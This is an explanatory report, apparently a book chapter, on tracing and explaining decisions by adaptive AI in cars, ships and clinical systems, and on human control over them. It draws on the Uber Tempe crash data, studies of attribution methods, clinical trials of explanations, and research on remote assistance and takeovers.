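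None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Most of the EU AI Act's duties do not apply directly to cars and marine equipment. The Act divides EU product laws into two groups. The duties apply directly to products in one group, which includes medical devices. The other group includes the laws on motor vehicles, marine equipment and civil aviation, where the EU already had detailed approval systems. For these, the Act mainly obliges the Commission to take its requirements into account when writing future technical rules under the sector's own laws. A European carmaker that retrains its pedestrian detector must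 therefore check the vehicle type-approval rules and UN Regulation No. 156 to find out whether it needs permission. Neither contains a duty on feedback loops like the one in Article 15 of the Act, although a robotaxi that learns from its own careful driving could develop such a loop.

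## Why decisions are hard to trace and what explanations can show

After a crash or a missed diagnosis, people want to know why the system did what it did. This can mean four different things:

1. What happened? A system has traceability if its records let someone reconstruct what it received, which version ran, and what it did.
2. How does the model work in general? A model is interpretable if a person can follow how it gets from any input to an output.
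3. Why did it give this output? An explanation answers this for a single case. It is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output, and merely plausible if it only sounds right.
4. Was the output justified? The answer depends on facts about the road or the patient, and on a standard for what a system should do.

Whether a decision can be traced and whether it is correct are separate questions. If a hospital adds up points for fever, heart rate and blood pressure, everyone can see why a patient scored 7, but the points may still be badly chosen. A neural network may correctly flag a patient whom every doctor missed, even though no one can explain why it did.

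### What the Tempe logs settled

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 left very detailed data. The NTSB used them to reconstruct how the software classified her as she pushed her bicycle across the road:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
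| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two paths |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Uber's car detected the pedestrian at about 350 feet and reported no sensor failure. Each time the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated a person walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history. When it finally recognised the danger, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed in this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

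The data also contradicted the operator's account. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no input from her, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and prosecutors later charged her.

Even the answer to the first question is slightly incomplete, because a communication delay prevented investigators from telling whether the car had begun to slow down before the operator grabbed the wheel. They also depended on Uber for the data. They could check the car's movements against Volvo's recorders, but apparently had no second source for the classifications.

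The second question has only a partial answer. Engineers could describe the rules people had written, such as the one that discarded an object's history, but not how the software turned laser echoes into the label "vehicle".

The logs contain no answer to the third question, and the NTSB's report gives two accounts of why the software never classified her as a pedestrian. According to one passage, she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not allow for jaywalkers. According to another, the software could recognise pedestrians but did not account for them crossing there, and it failed to recognise her because identifying objects is difficult. The repair depends on which account is right, because a programmer can fix a missing rule in an afternoon, while poor recognition may require new training data and a new network.

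Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018. That version recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The result is encouraging for the later version, although Uber ran the simulation itself. It doesn't show which of the changes made in the intervening six months prevented the simulated crash, or why the old version failed.

The logs help with the fourth question but don't fully answer it. When the software recognised the danger, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian and travelling at 43 mph. By a rough calculation, braking immediately at the software's maximum of 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would still have hit her at a little over 30 mph. Applying the brakes at full force immediately might just have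 stopped the car in time.

The record of a single crash can't show whether Uber should have allowed harder braking, because that depends on how many false alarms it would have caused. The NTSB used other evidence to judge the design. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators had reported people crossing between intersections. In Volvo's simulations, the car's standard emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

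### Secrecy and complexity

Some systems are hard to understand only because their owners keep them secret. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, cites COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its statistics are simple enough for any trained reviewer to follow, so requiring disclosure would solve most of the problem. The first Epic Sepsis Model was similar because it was a regression with fixed coefficients, which is easy to read for anyone who has them.

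Disclosure explains much less about a pedestrian detector's decisions. If a company published all of the detector's weights, an investigator could recompute any output exactly without learning why the detector classified a bicycle in the dark as a vehicle. Explanation methods are meant to provide such reasons.

### How attribution methods work

Most of these methods give each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the output. The simplest is a saliency map. If $f$ is the network's score for pneumonia and $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, the map displays

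$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

This method uses the same calculus as training, but measures the effect of changing a pixel instead of a weight. The slope can mislead where the output has levelled off. Suppose a risk score rises by one point for every heartbeat per minute above 80, up to 150, and then stays at 70 points. For a patient at 160, the slope is zero, so the method gives the heart rate no importance, even though all 70 points come from the heart rate.

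Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up the slopes on the way from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

With a baseline of 80, the average slope is 70/80. Multiplying this by the difference of 80 beats gives the correct 70 points. But someone has to choose the baseline, and for images it is often a black image. A black pixel then gets zero credit whatever its role, because $x_i - x_i'$ is zero. Air looks dark on a chest X-ray, so the method may give little credit to the dark area that reveals a collapsed lung.

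Grad-CAM produces the coloured heatmaps that doctors are most likely to see. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and 20 of them used Grad-CAM, more than any other method. Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, which contains coarse maps of where the network found certain patterns. It weights each map by its average effect on the score, adds the maps up and keeps the positive values. A typical network reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a map of 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. The heatmap can therefore highlight part of a lung but not a thin line within it.

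SHAP is a common way to explain predictions from data in tables. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Suppose a sepsis model gives a risk of 5 percent for a patient with neither fever nor a fast heart rate, 10 percent with fever alone, 15 percent with a fast heart rate alone, and 40 percent with both. Fever adds 5 points if counted first and 25 if counted second, so its share is the average, 15. The fast heart rate gets 20. The shares add up to the whole rise of 35 points, but they don't show that the two signs together raise the risk far more than either does alone.

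These numbers all describe the model, not the patient. Lowering a fever with paracetamol would lower the score without curing the infection. Agrell and colleagues use Judea Pearl's ranking of causal questions, in which answering "why" requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. An engineer can find that out for a model by rerunning it with a different temperature reading, but no one can observe how the same patient would have fared under different conditions.

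### Tests that some explanations fail

A convincing heatmap may have little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated this with two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed its ability to recognise anything. In the other, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change in both cases.

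Researchers randomised a network's upper layers to test whether the explanations of its decisions would change. Simple gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation was popular for its crisp pictures, but those pictures changed very little. It worked much like an edge detector, outlining the bird in a photograph whether or not the network could still recognise birds.

Later research found similar problems in other explanation methods. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) explained mathematically why several related techniques largely ignore a network's later layers. Arun and colleagues (2021) tested eight kinds of saliency map on chest X-rays, and each failed at least one test, such as locating the abnormality or giving similar maps for two networks trained in the same way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2024) proved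 that for sufficiently flexible models, methods such as integrated gradients and SHAP can do no better than random guessing on some simple questions, such as whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output.

Binder and colleagues (2023) argued that these tests can rank methods unfairly when they randomise weights from the top down, because a partly random network still passes on much of the image's structure. Failing such a test is therefore a reason to suspect a method, while passing shows only that its map depends on the network in some way. A map that passes may still be unstable. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* warns that moving an electrode slightly can shift the highlighted part of a heart trace without changing the diagnosis.

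Researchers sometimes blame the heatmap for faults in the model. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* lists surgical staples, pen marks and scanner artefacts among the irrelevant things that heatmaps highlight. If the network used the staples to recognise cancer, the heatmap was correct, and a developer could use it to find the fault. A heatmap is dangerous when it highlights the tumour even though the network used the staples.

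### Whether explanations protect clinicians

Even a faithful explanation helps only if the person who sees it draws the right conclusion. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 randomized trial published in JAMA. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to judge from written cases and chest X-rays whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure. The participants saw AI predictions, some from an ordinary model and others from a deliberately biased one. Half of the participants also saw image-based explanations.

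| | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The baseline, from cases without AI, was 73.0 percent. With the biased model, the explanations recovered 2.3 points, with a 95 percent interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial therefore provides no good evidence that explanations helped against bias, although they may have recovered more than half of the loss. Even with explanations, participants did clearly worse than they did without AI.

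This result is striking because the explanations exposed the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. A radiologist might have questioned what bone density has to do with pneumonia. But the participants were not radiologists, and Healthcare Dive reported that nearly 67 percent of them did not know a model could be systematically biased. Training might therefore help, though the trial did not test it.

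Later studies are more favourable to explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists had an average accuracy of 79.9 percent with AI predictions alone and 82.7 percent when they also saw explanations in terms they use themselves. With the explanations, 34 improved, 22 stayed the same and 20 got worse, so the average gain does not protect every patient.

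The most relevant recent trial tested explanations in words. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists the same 20 cases, ranging from easy to very difficult. One group worked alone. The others got one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, an older language model: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those given a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

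Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch its errors, but their data only partly support this. GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 percent when it gave a plain diagnosis, so some of the advantage came from better advice. Among cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every format, the gain was no longer significant, although this comparison left out the cases where advice could make the most difference.

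Radiologists accepted about 30 percent of wrong diagnoses when these came with step-by-step reasoning, 25 to 31 percent when they came as a plain diagnosis with hardly any reasoning, and 63 to 80 percent when they came in the list of five. Radiologists therefore caught far more errors with step-by-step reasoning than with the list, but apparently no more than with the plain diagnosis.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* tested whether doctors examine explanations by giving them false ones, made by shuffling the stated reasons for insulin doses in ten cases. GPT-4 allows a similar comparison because its reasoning can be wrong even when its diagnosis is right. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning for a correct diagnosis accepted the diagnosis 91 percent of the time when the reasoning was correct and 94 percent when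 it was wrong. They seem to have judged the diagnosis by their own knowledge and paid little attention to errors in the reasoning.

Other evidence is mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, but also reports that reassuring explanations sometimes led to over-reliance. In the review of 51 imaging studies, 23 of the 34 that measured the effect on decisions found an improvement. Only six directly measured whether explanations better protected clinicians against wrong advice. Two of those found a clear benefit and two found harm. Most of the 51 studies involved ten clinicians or fewer, so these counts are weak evidence.

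In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons gave saliency heatmaps the lowest satisfaction score of the methods tested. One said that a map shows where the AI is looking "but not whether it's confident about its predictions".

### Readable models, validation, or neither

Three well-known positions draw different conclusions from the weakness of such explanations.

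Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. In a 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, she argues that a simple explanation of a complicated model must be wrong in some cases, since an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She also argues that interpretable models are often just as accurate when the data is well structured, such as age and laboratory values. A short list of rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used in US courts.

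A case that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 supports her. Models trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the records because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, but a model that sent them home on this basis could have killed them. Doctors could see and remove the rule in a readable model, even though it would have raised the model's score on an accuracy test using the same records.

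Rudin's advice is hard to follow for camera images and lidar, where nobody has found a readable model that generally matches a deep network. Readability can also make mistakes harder to notice. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), people who saw the inner workings of a simple model for apartment prices were worse at noticing its large mistakes than people who saw only its outputs. But the sepsis model in Afdideh and colleagues' experiment uses data from patient records, so a developer of such a model should at least have to show that a readable version performs worse.

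In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current explanation methods can't justify a decision about an individual patient. A heatmap over the lower lung doesn't show whether the network responded to fluid, the shape of the heart or something irrelevant, so doctors tend to assume it responded to whatever they would have relied on themselves. The researchers consider thorough validation on varied patients a better protection, and would keep explanations mainly for developers looking for faults.

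The trials fit this view well. But validation covers only the version tested, and it can mislead when the model has influenced the records. In the asthma case, an expert read the model and found a problem that a test on the records would have hidden. A developer who relies on validation also needs either someone to inspect the model or data on what happens to patients when doctors follow it.

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, questions whether medicine needs explanations at all. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that they still don't fully understand how lithium treats bipolar disorder. Evidence that these drugs work justifies their use. Requiring explanations for software's decisions would then set a stricter standard than the one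 for drugs, and might lead to deaths if the model that people can understand is less accurate.

This argument is strong for a locked model that has improved patients' outcomes in a trial, but much weaker for most systems in this field. Lithium is the same substance in every hospital and every year, whereas a sepsis model changes with each release, and even the same version can perform very differently at two hospitals. Drugs also have to improve patients' health, while many models have only been shown to predict it. London asks for validation in the specific use, so he might accept both points. His comparison is then a better reason to demand better trials of clinical software than to leave opaque software alone.

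### Driving models that give reasons

Some driving models produce sentences such as "slowing down because a pedestrian is about to cross". Such a sentence would be much easier for passengers and investigators to use than a heatmap, if it accurately described why the model slowed the car.

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim et al., 2018) distinguishes explanations based on what the driving network actually used from rationalizations, which only have to fit the scene. The training data came from people who watched videos of other people's driving and wrote down why the driver might have acted that way. A model that imitates these sentences learns what a sensible observer would write, but that training alone does not tie its sentences to the computation that moved the car. Kim and colleagues therefore added a link between the image regions used by the driving network and those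 used by the model that wrote the explanations.

Newer models write out their reasoning before they choose a path, which looks more promising. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that additional training improved the consistency between reasoning and action by 37 percent. Faithful reasoning has to be consistent with the action, but consistency doesn't show that the reasoning led to the action. The model could pick the path mainly from the car's speed and route, and produce a matching sentence from the same information.

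*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that written reasoning can have little effect on a driving model's plan. The researchers trained models to reason in words and then plan, and removed different parts of the input. Planning got much worse without information about the car's own motion and route, but hardly changed without the written reasoning. They suspect that the reasoning is a by-product of training. The result covers the models they trained and may not hold for every design.

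An engineer can test a car's explanation for a decision in a simulator. Suppose the car stops at a red light with a pedestrian in front of it, and the explanation gives the pedestrian as the reason. The engineer has to remove the pedestrian and the red light separately, because the car might stop for either one alone. If the car still stops without the pedestrian, the explanation could still be true. If it drives on when only the pedestrian is there, the explanation was wrong, and the car may not stop for a pedestrian who crosses where there is no light.

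Most of these models are research systems or under trial, and robotaxi companies don't appear to base their safety arguments on the models' written explanations. The issue is more immediate for clinical assistants because doctors already use language models. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons a language model gives can misrepresent how it reached its answer.

### When the version that decided no longer exists

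Nearly all of these methods require a working copy of the model. Once a network has been overwritten, an engineer can't compute its gradients or rerun it with a pedestrian removed from the input. The quality of any later explanation of a changing system therefore depends on what the operator saved.

Versioned learning makes it easy to identify which version of the software made a decision. The NTSB could name the version in the Tempe car and establish that Uber's other cars of the same model used it too. A network with 10 million parameters, at four bytes each, takes up 40 megabytes, so a company can easily store every release indefinitely. It also has to keep the training data to find out why a model learned a fault, and the maps, thresholds and image-processing settings to reproduce an output. Settings outside the network can matter a lot, as they did for the kidney model that failed on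 a different file format.

Continual learning in use makes this harder. If the same network updated itself every second, saving each copy would take about 3.5 terabytes a day. The system could instead save one copy a day and all the data in between, so that an engineer could replay the updates. The replay must use the data in its original order. The imaginary heart monitor, which starts with a normal rate of 80, ends at 79.8 after readings of 100 and then 60, but at 80.2 if the order is reversed. For large networks, even a correct replay may give slightly different results, because computers round numbers and parallel processors may add them in a different order each time.

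The clinical assistant's growing store of notes is harder to reconstruct than its parameters. An investigator needs the notes as they were when the assistant answered, including any that someone has since deleted. Deleting a misleading note protects later patients, but it may also destroy evidence about an earlier case unless the system keeps an archive that the assistant can't read. The hospital also has to protect this archive and justify keeping it, because it contains patient data.

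### Recorders on cars and ships, logs in hospitals

Existing recording duties come from a time when a person made the decisions, and they differ a great deal between the three sectors.

| Record | What it keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Car event data recorder | Speed, braking, seat belts, airbags | A few seconds around a crash |
| Recorder for automated lane keeping (UN Regulation No. 157) | When the system was on, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres | At least 2,500 events, or about six months of use |
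| Ship's voyage data recorder | Position, speed, radar picture, rudder and engine orders, voices on the bridge | 48 hours in a protected capsule, 30 days on board |
| Logs under the EU AI Act | Events relevant to risks and monitoring | At least six months |

New cars in the EU must have an event data recorder. In the United States the recorder is optional, but federal rules specify what it must record if a carmaker installs one. If the Tempe car had carried only this device, investigators would have known its speed and that nobody braked, but not when the software classified what it detected as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. They got the table of those classifications from equipment belonging to the company, which was developing the software and wanted the data for its own use.

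The recorder for automated lane keeping is meant to show whether the car or the person was driving. It must also make the software version identifiable for each event, which is a useful rule for systems that change. It doesn't have to record what the software perceived.

Large cargo ships on international voyages have to carry a voyage data recorder, which preserves more of the surroundings than a car's recorder does. After a collision, investigators can replay the radar picture and listen to the officers discussing the other ship. These conversations are often the best evidence of why a crew turned late. If software chooses the manoeuvre, there may be no conversation to record. The international standard for these recorders doesn't require the camera images, the classifications or the model's parameters, so a ship that relied on learned software would need to store those too.

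Hospitals keep patient records for years, and US privacy rules require them to log activity in systems that hold patient data. These records and logs don't necessarily show which version of a model produced a score, or from which inputs. The EU AI Act's logging requirements come closer to ensuring this, but they won't apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028. The Act doesn't specify most of what the logs must contain, and it requires them to be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months.

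Keeping logs for six months would be enough for a ship, because a collision is noticed quickly, but it can be too short for a diagnosis. A diabetic patient who wrongly gets a "test again later" result from an eye-screening program may not come back for a year, and by then the hospital could have lawfully deleted the log of the first test. EU law requires makers of medical devices to keep their technical documentation for at least ten years after selling the last device, so a description of the program could still exist long after the log of this patient's test is gone.

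## What human control requires and how it fails

Human control lets somebody change what the system does in time to prevent harm, whereas logs and explanations help people understand a decision afterwards. Carmakers, shipping companies and hospitals all promise human control, but they mean very different things by it.

### Four forms of control

- **Approving each action:** the system makes a proposal, and nothing happens until a person agrees. A radiologist who confirms a tumour outline works this way.
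- **Supervising with power to intervene:** the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. This is the job of a driver in a Level 2 car.
- **Advising on request:** the system asks a person for help when it is unsure, and then carries on by itself. Waymo's remote assistance is an example.
- **Setting limits beforehand:** people decide where and within what bounds the system may operate, and take no part in its individual decisions. The dose range of the insulin pump is such a limit.

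The forms of human control differ in who has to notice a problem. A supervising driver has to spot the danger without help. With advice on request, the car has to detect that it needs help, so it won't request any if it makes a mistake with high confidence.

Human approval can also fail because people see only what the software shows them. On the imaginary ward of 1,000 patients, the sepsis model raises about 113 alerts. A clinician can check each one, but no alert prompts a check of the other 887 patients, 19 of whom have sepsis. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* (2023) describes the same problem at an English local authority that used software to find older people at risk of falling. Staff could review the people the software flagged, but data protection law also covers those it rated as low-risk, and checking a whole population by hand is impractical.

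### Tracking and tracing

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it an influential definition in 2018, with two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and would behave differently if the relevant facts or reasons were different.
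- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may hold that person responsible for them.

Tracking requires more than correct results. In a well-known example, a network distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by relying on the snow behind most of the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

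The Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses in the autumn of 2025 failed the tracking condition. Drivers must wait because a child may cross, but the cars moved off because their software calculated that they were in the way. They came closer to meeting the tracing condition, since Waymo's engineers found the cause within weeks. But until then, apparently nobody at the company understood what the new release could do beside a school bus.

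A crewless ship might meet a fishing boat trailing a long net. A good officer would keep clear of both. If the software keeps a fixed distance from every hull but ignores nets, it tracks only part of the officer's reasons. Tracing then depends on whether someone ashore knows about this limitation and accepts responsibility for sending the ship through fishing grounds.

A sepsis alert can fail less visibly. If the model has learned that a doctor's order for a blood culture predicts sepsis, its score partly reflects the doctor's suspicion, so the alert helps least with patients nobody suspects. Tracing fails if the developers know about this weakness but assume clinicians will allow for it, while the clinicians feel responsible but overestimate the model. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders.

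On their account, a designer or legislator can exercise control in advance, without anyone being close to the individual decision, for example by giving automated cars separate lanes so that they never meet a cyclist. Albrecht and colleagues disagree that limits set beforehand count as meaningful control, because they think a person can be responsible for a weighty decision only if that person is involved in it. They conclude that such control is incompatible with the highest levels of autonomy. An operator who keeps pace with the system has to approve decisions without really assessing them, because assessing each one would slow the system down.

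This dispute is partly about what a word means, but it has practical consequences. Nobody has meaningful control over a robotaxi's braking by Albrecht and colleagues' standard. Somebody might by the other standard, but that person has to renew their understanding with every release, because an update can break the tracking condition without anyone noticing.

The tracking condition also does not specify whose reasons count when, for example, a driver wants to arrive early but the law requires a lower speed. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio develop the condition for cars that share the driving with a person, such as Teslas with Autopilot. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that designers cannot use the concept of meaningful human control until an ambiguity in its current formulations is resolved.

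### What an intervention needs

Under any definition of human control, a person can prevent a particular harm only if they notice the problem, understand it, have enough time, have the skill and controls to act, and have the authority to do so. If each of these five conditions is met 95 percent of the time when the earlier ones are met, the intervention works in only $0.95^5$, or about 77 percent, of cases.

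In Tempe the first step failed. The operator was looking away, and the car's alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to make up for her inattention. Her skill, controls and authority to brake therefore made no difference.

Authority is easy to overlook because it depends on the organisation. European data protection authorities advised in 2017 that a human check counts only if the person has the "authority and competence to change the decision". A nurse who must call a doctor before ignoring an alert lacks that authority. A radiologist with 100 scans to confirm before lunch may formally have that authority but not enough time to use it.

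### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why these steps tend to fail together. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about industrial plants, such as chemical works, where a computer ran the process and an operator watched.

Her argument starts with the designer, who sees the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't automate, which are often the hardest, and has to take over when the automation fails. Taking over requires more skill than ordinary operation because something has already gone wrong, but skills fade without use. An experienced operator who has only watched for a year may have lost the skills needed to take over.

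A person who takes over control also needs to know the current situation. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over has no such preparation.

Watching is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch on a display for more than about half an hour when little was happening. An automatic alarm helps, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Monitoring a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than people do is what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", since the operator has no good way to judge which of its decisions are wrong.

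She suggested that operators could control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator. She recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is cheap and simple. She also argued that systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault hides the fault until it is out of control. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, since their operators get the least practice.

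Airlines follow much of this advice. Their pilots rely heavily on automation but regularly practise emergencies in simulators, and airline flying is very safe. So her argument supports spending money on training more than it supports giving up automation. Car buyers, however, get no simulator training.

### Drivers who have to take over

A Level 3 car prompts its driver to take over when it reaches its limits. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of such handovers, mostly in simulators, and found an average takeover time of just under three seconds. Drivers holding a phone or another device took longer. Drivers who had already taken over in the same experiment were faster, which suggests that a driver who gets a first request after months of smooth trips would be slower than average.

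The slowest drivers' response times matter more than the average. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency, and they took between about 2 and 26 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 60 metres in 2 seconds and 800 metres in 26 seconds.

Drivers can respond quickly to a takeover request and still respond poorly. In Gold and colleagues (2013), drivers given five seconds' warning reacted sooner than those given seven, but generally worse. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed up to about 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over, so measurements of takeover time should continue after drivers put their hands on the wheel.

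UN Regulation No. 157, the rule for automated lane keeping, deals sensibly with slow driver responses. The car must ordinarily give the driver at least ten seconds to take over, and it must bring itself to a stop if nobody responds. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study would have missed that deadline, but the car could still have reached a safe state.

Level 2 cars are harder to make safe because the driver has to notice the fault, often without any prompt from the car. *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a handbook on medical device regulation, uses them to illustrate overtrust. Such a car might drive 100,000 km before its first accident, and by then the driver may no longer be paying enough attention to prevent it.

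### Remote assistance

Robotaxis avoid sudden handovers by keeping the car in control. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote staff do not watch the cars continuously. They answer questions from a car, which can use or reject the answer. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43.

Safety critics say this ratio means there are too few remote operators. Human Progress, a website that collects good news about technology and living standards, presents it as proof that the cars handle nearly everything themselves. It also mentions that Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three cars before loosening the rule.

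The workload matters more than the ratio. Waymo's cars in California needed help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles between July and September. If that rate held everywhere, the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in February would produce about 19,600 requests, or fewer than two an hour for each agent on duty. This estimate combines figures from different months, but it suggests that agents normally have time to answer.

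Agents may not have time to help when many cars ask at once. If a power cut disabled a city's traffic lights and 1,000 cars asked for help at the same moment, 70 agents taking 30 seconds per answer would need about seven minutes to reach the last car. Waymo said that a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 caused a spike in requests, and that delays in answering them added to traffic jams.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares seven companies. None of them disclosed how often its staff intervene. Their practices differ considerably:

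- Tesla's remote staff may drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph. Waymo's agents only advise, although The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that a special team in the United States could move a stopped vehicle.
- Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, has no remote driving. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that a truck pulls over safely if nobody answers its request. The company's staff work 12-hour shifts.
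- The average one-way delay in the connection ranges from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, with worst cases of up to 500.

Markey's office emphasizes these delays. They matter for remote driving, since a car at 10 mph moves 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. They matter much less when a person advises a stationary car, because the person takes far longer to think than the signal takes to arrive. A 12-hour shift may also be less of a problem than it sounds, because Bainbridge's half-hour limit applies to people who have to watch for rare events, whereas Aurora's staff wait for a truck to call them.

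The school-bus case in Austin on 12 January 2026 is more worrying, because the arrangement worked as Waymo intended until the remote agent answered. According to the NTSB, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Three other cars passed the bus. The Waymo car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt. These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

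Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The agent probably had a US licence, because they were in Michigan and the staff whom Waymo allows to work without one are overseas. A slow connection also seems unlikely to be the cause. The stop arms were still out when the car moved off, so an image a fraction of a second old would have shown the same scene.

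The companies all told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. This safeguard is weakest when a car requests help. A car can reject an instruction to drive into a wall because it detects the wall, but if it requests help to determine whether a bus is displaying its signals, it has no reliable answer of its own to compare with the agent's.

Even a low error rate would matter at this scale. If agents got one answer in 1,000 wrong, 19,600 requests a week would produce about 20 wrong answers, most of them harmless. The car could require a second agent's answer before passing a possible school bus. If each agent made errors at that rate, independently of the other, both would be wrong once in a million cases, but a poor camera angle could easily mislead both.

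Remote staff can't help with sudden dangers. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica at 17 mph or less, the car braked by itself. Another NTSB report shows that a remote agent called 911 and directed the car to the curb afterwards.

### One operator and several ships

Time is less of a problem on a ship. In the crossing encounter from the first section, the software detects the other vessel fifteen minutes before a collision would occur and has to turn about seven minutes before it. An operator on shore has at most about eight minutes, which is plenty for approving a turn but less than the quarter of an hour Bainbridge's operators took to get a feel for the process.

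Rødseth and colleagues (2022) turn this into a design rule in a Norwegian proposal for approving autonomous ships. The software must be able to predict how long it can keep the ship safe without help, and that time must always be longer than the operator's maximum response time. If an operator needs up to five minutes, the software has to call at least twelve minutes before the collision, so it must recognise by then that it will need help.

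One person may also be in charge of several ships. The European research project MUNIN, which ended in 2015, planned for one operator to monitor six. Suppose each ship needs the operator's full attention for 15 minutes in a 12-hour watch, at random times. When one ship calls, the chance that at least one of the other five already occupies the operator is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{47}{48}\right)^5 \approx 10\%$$

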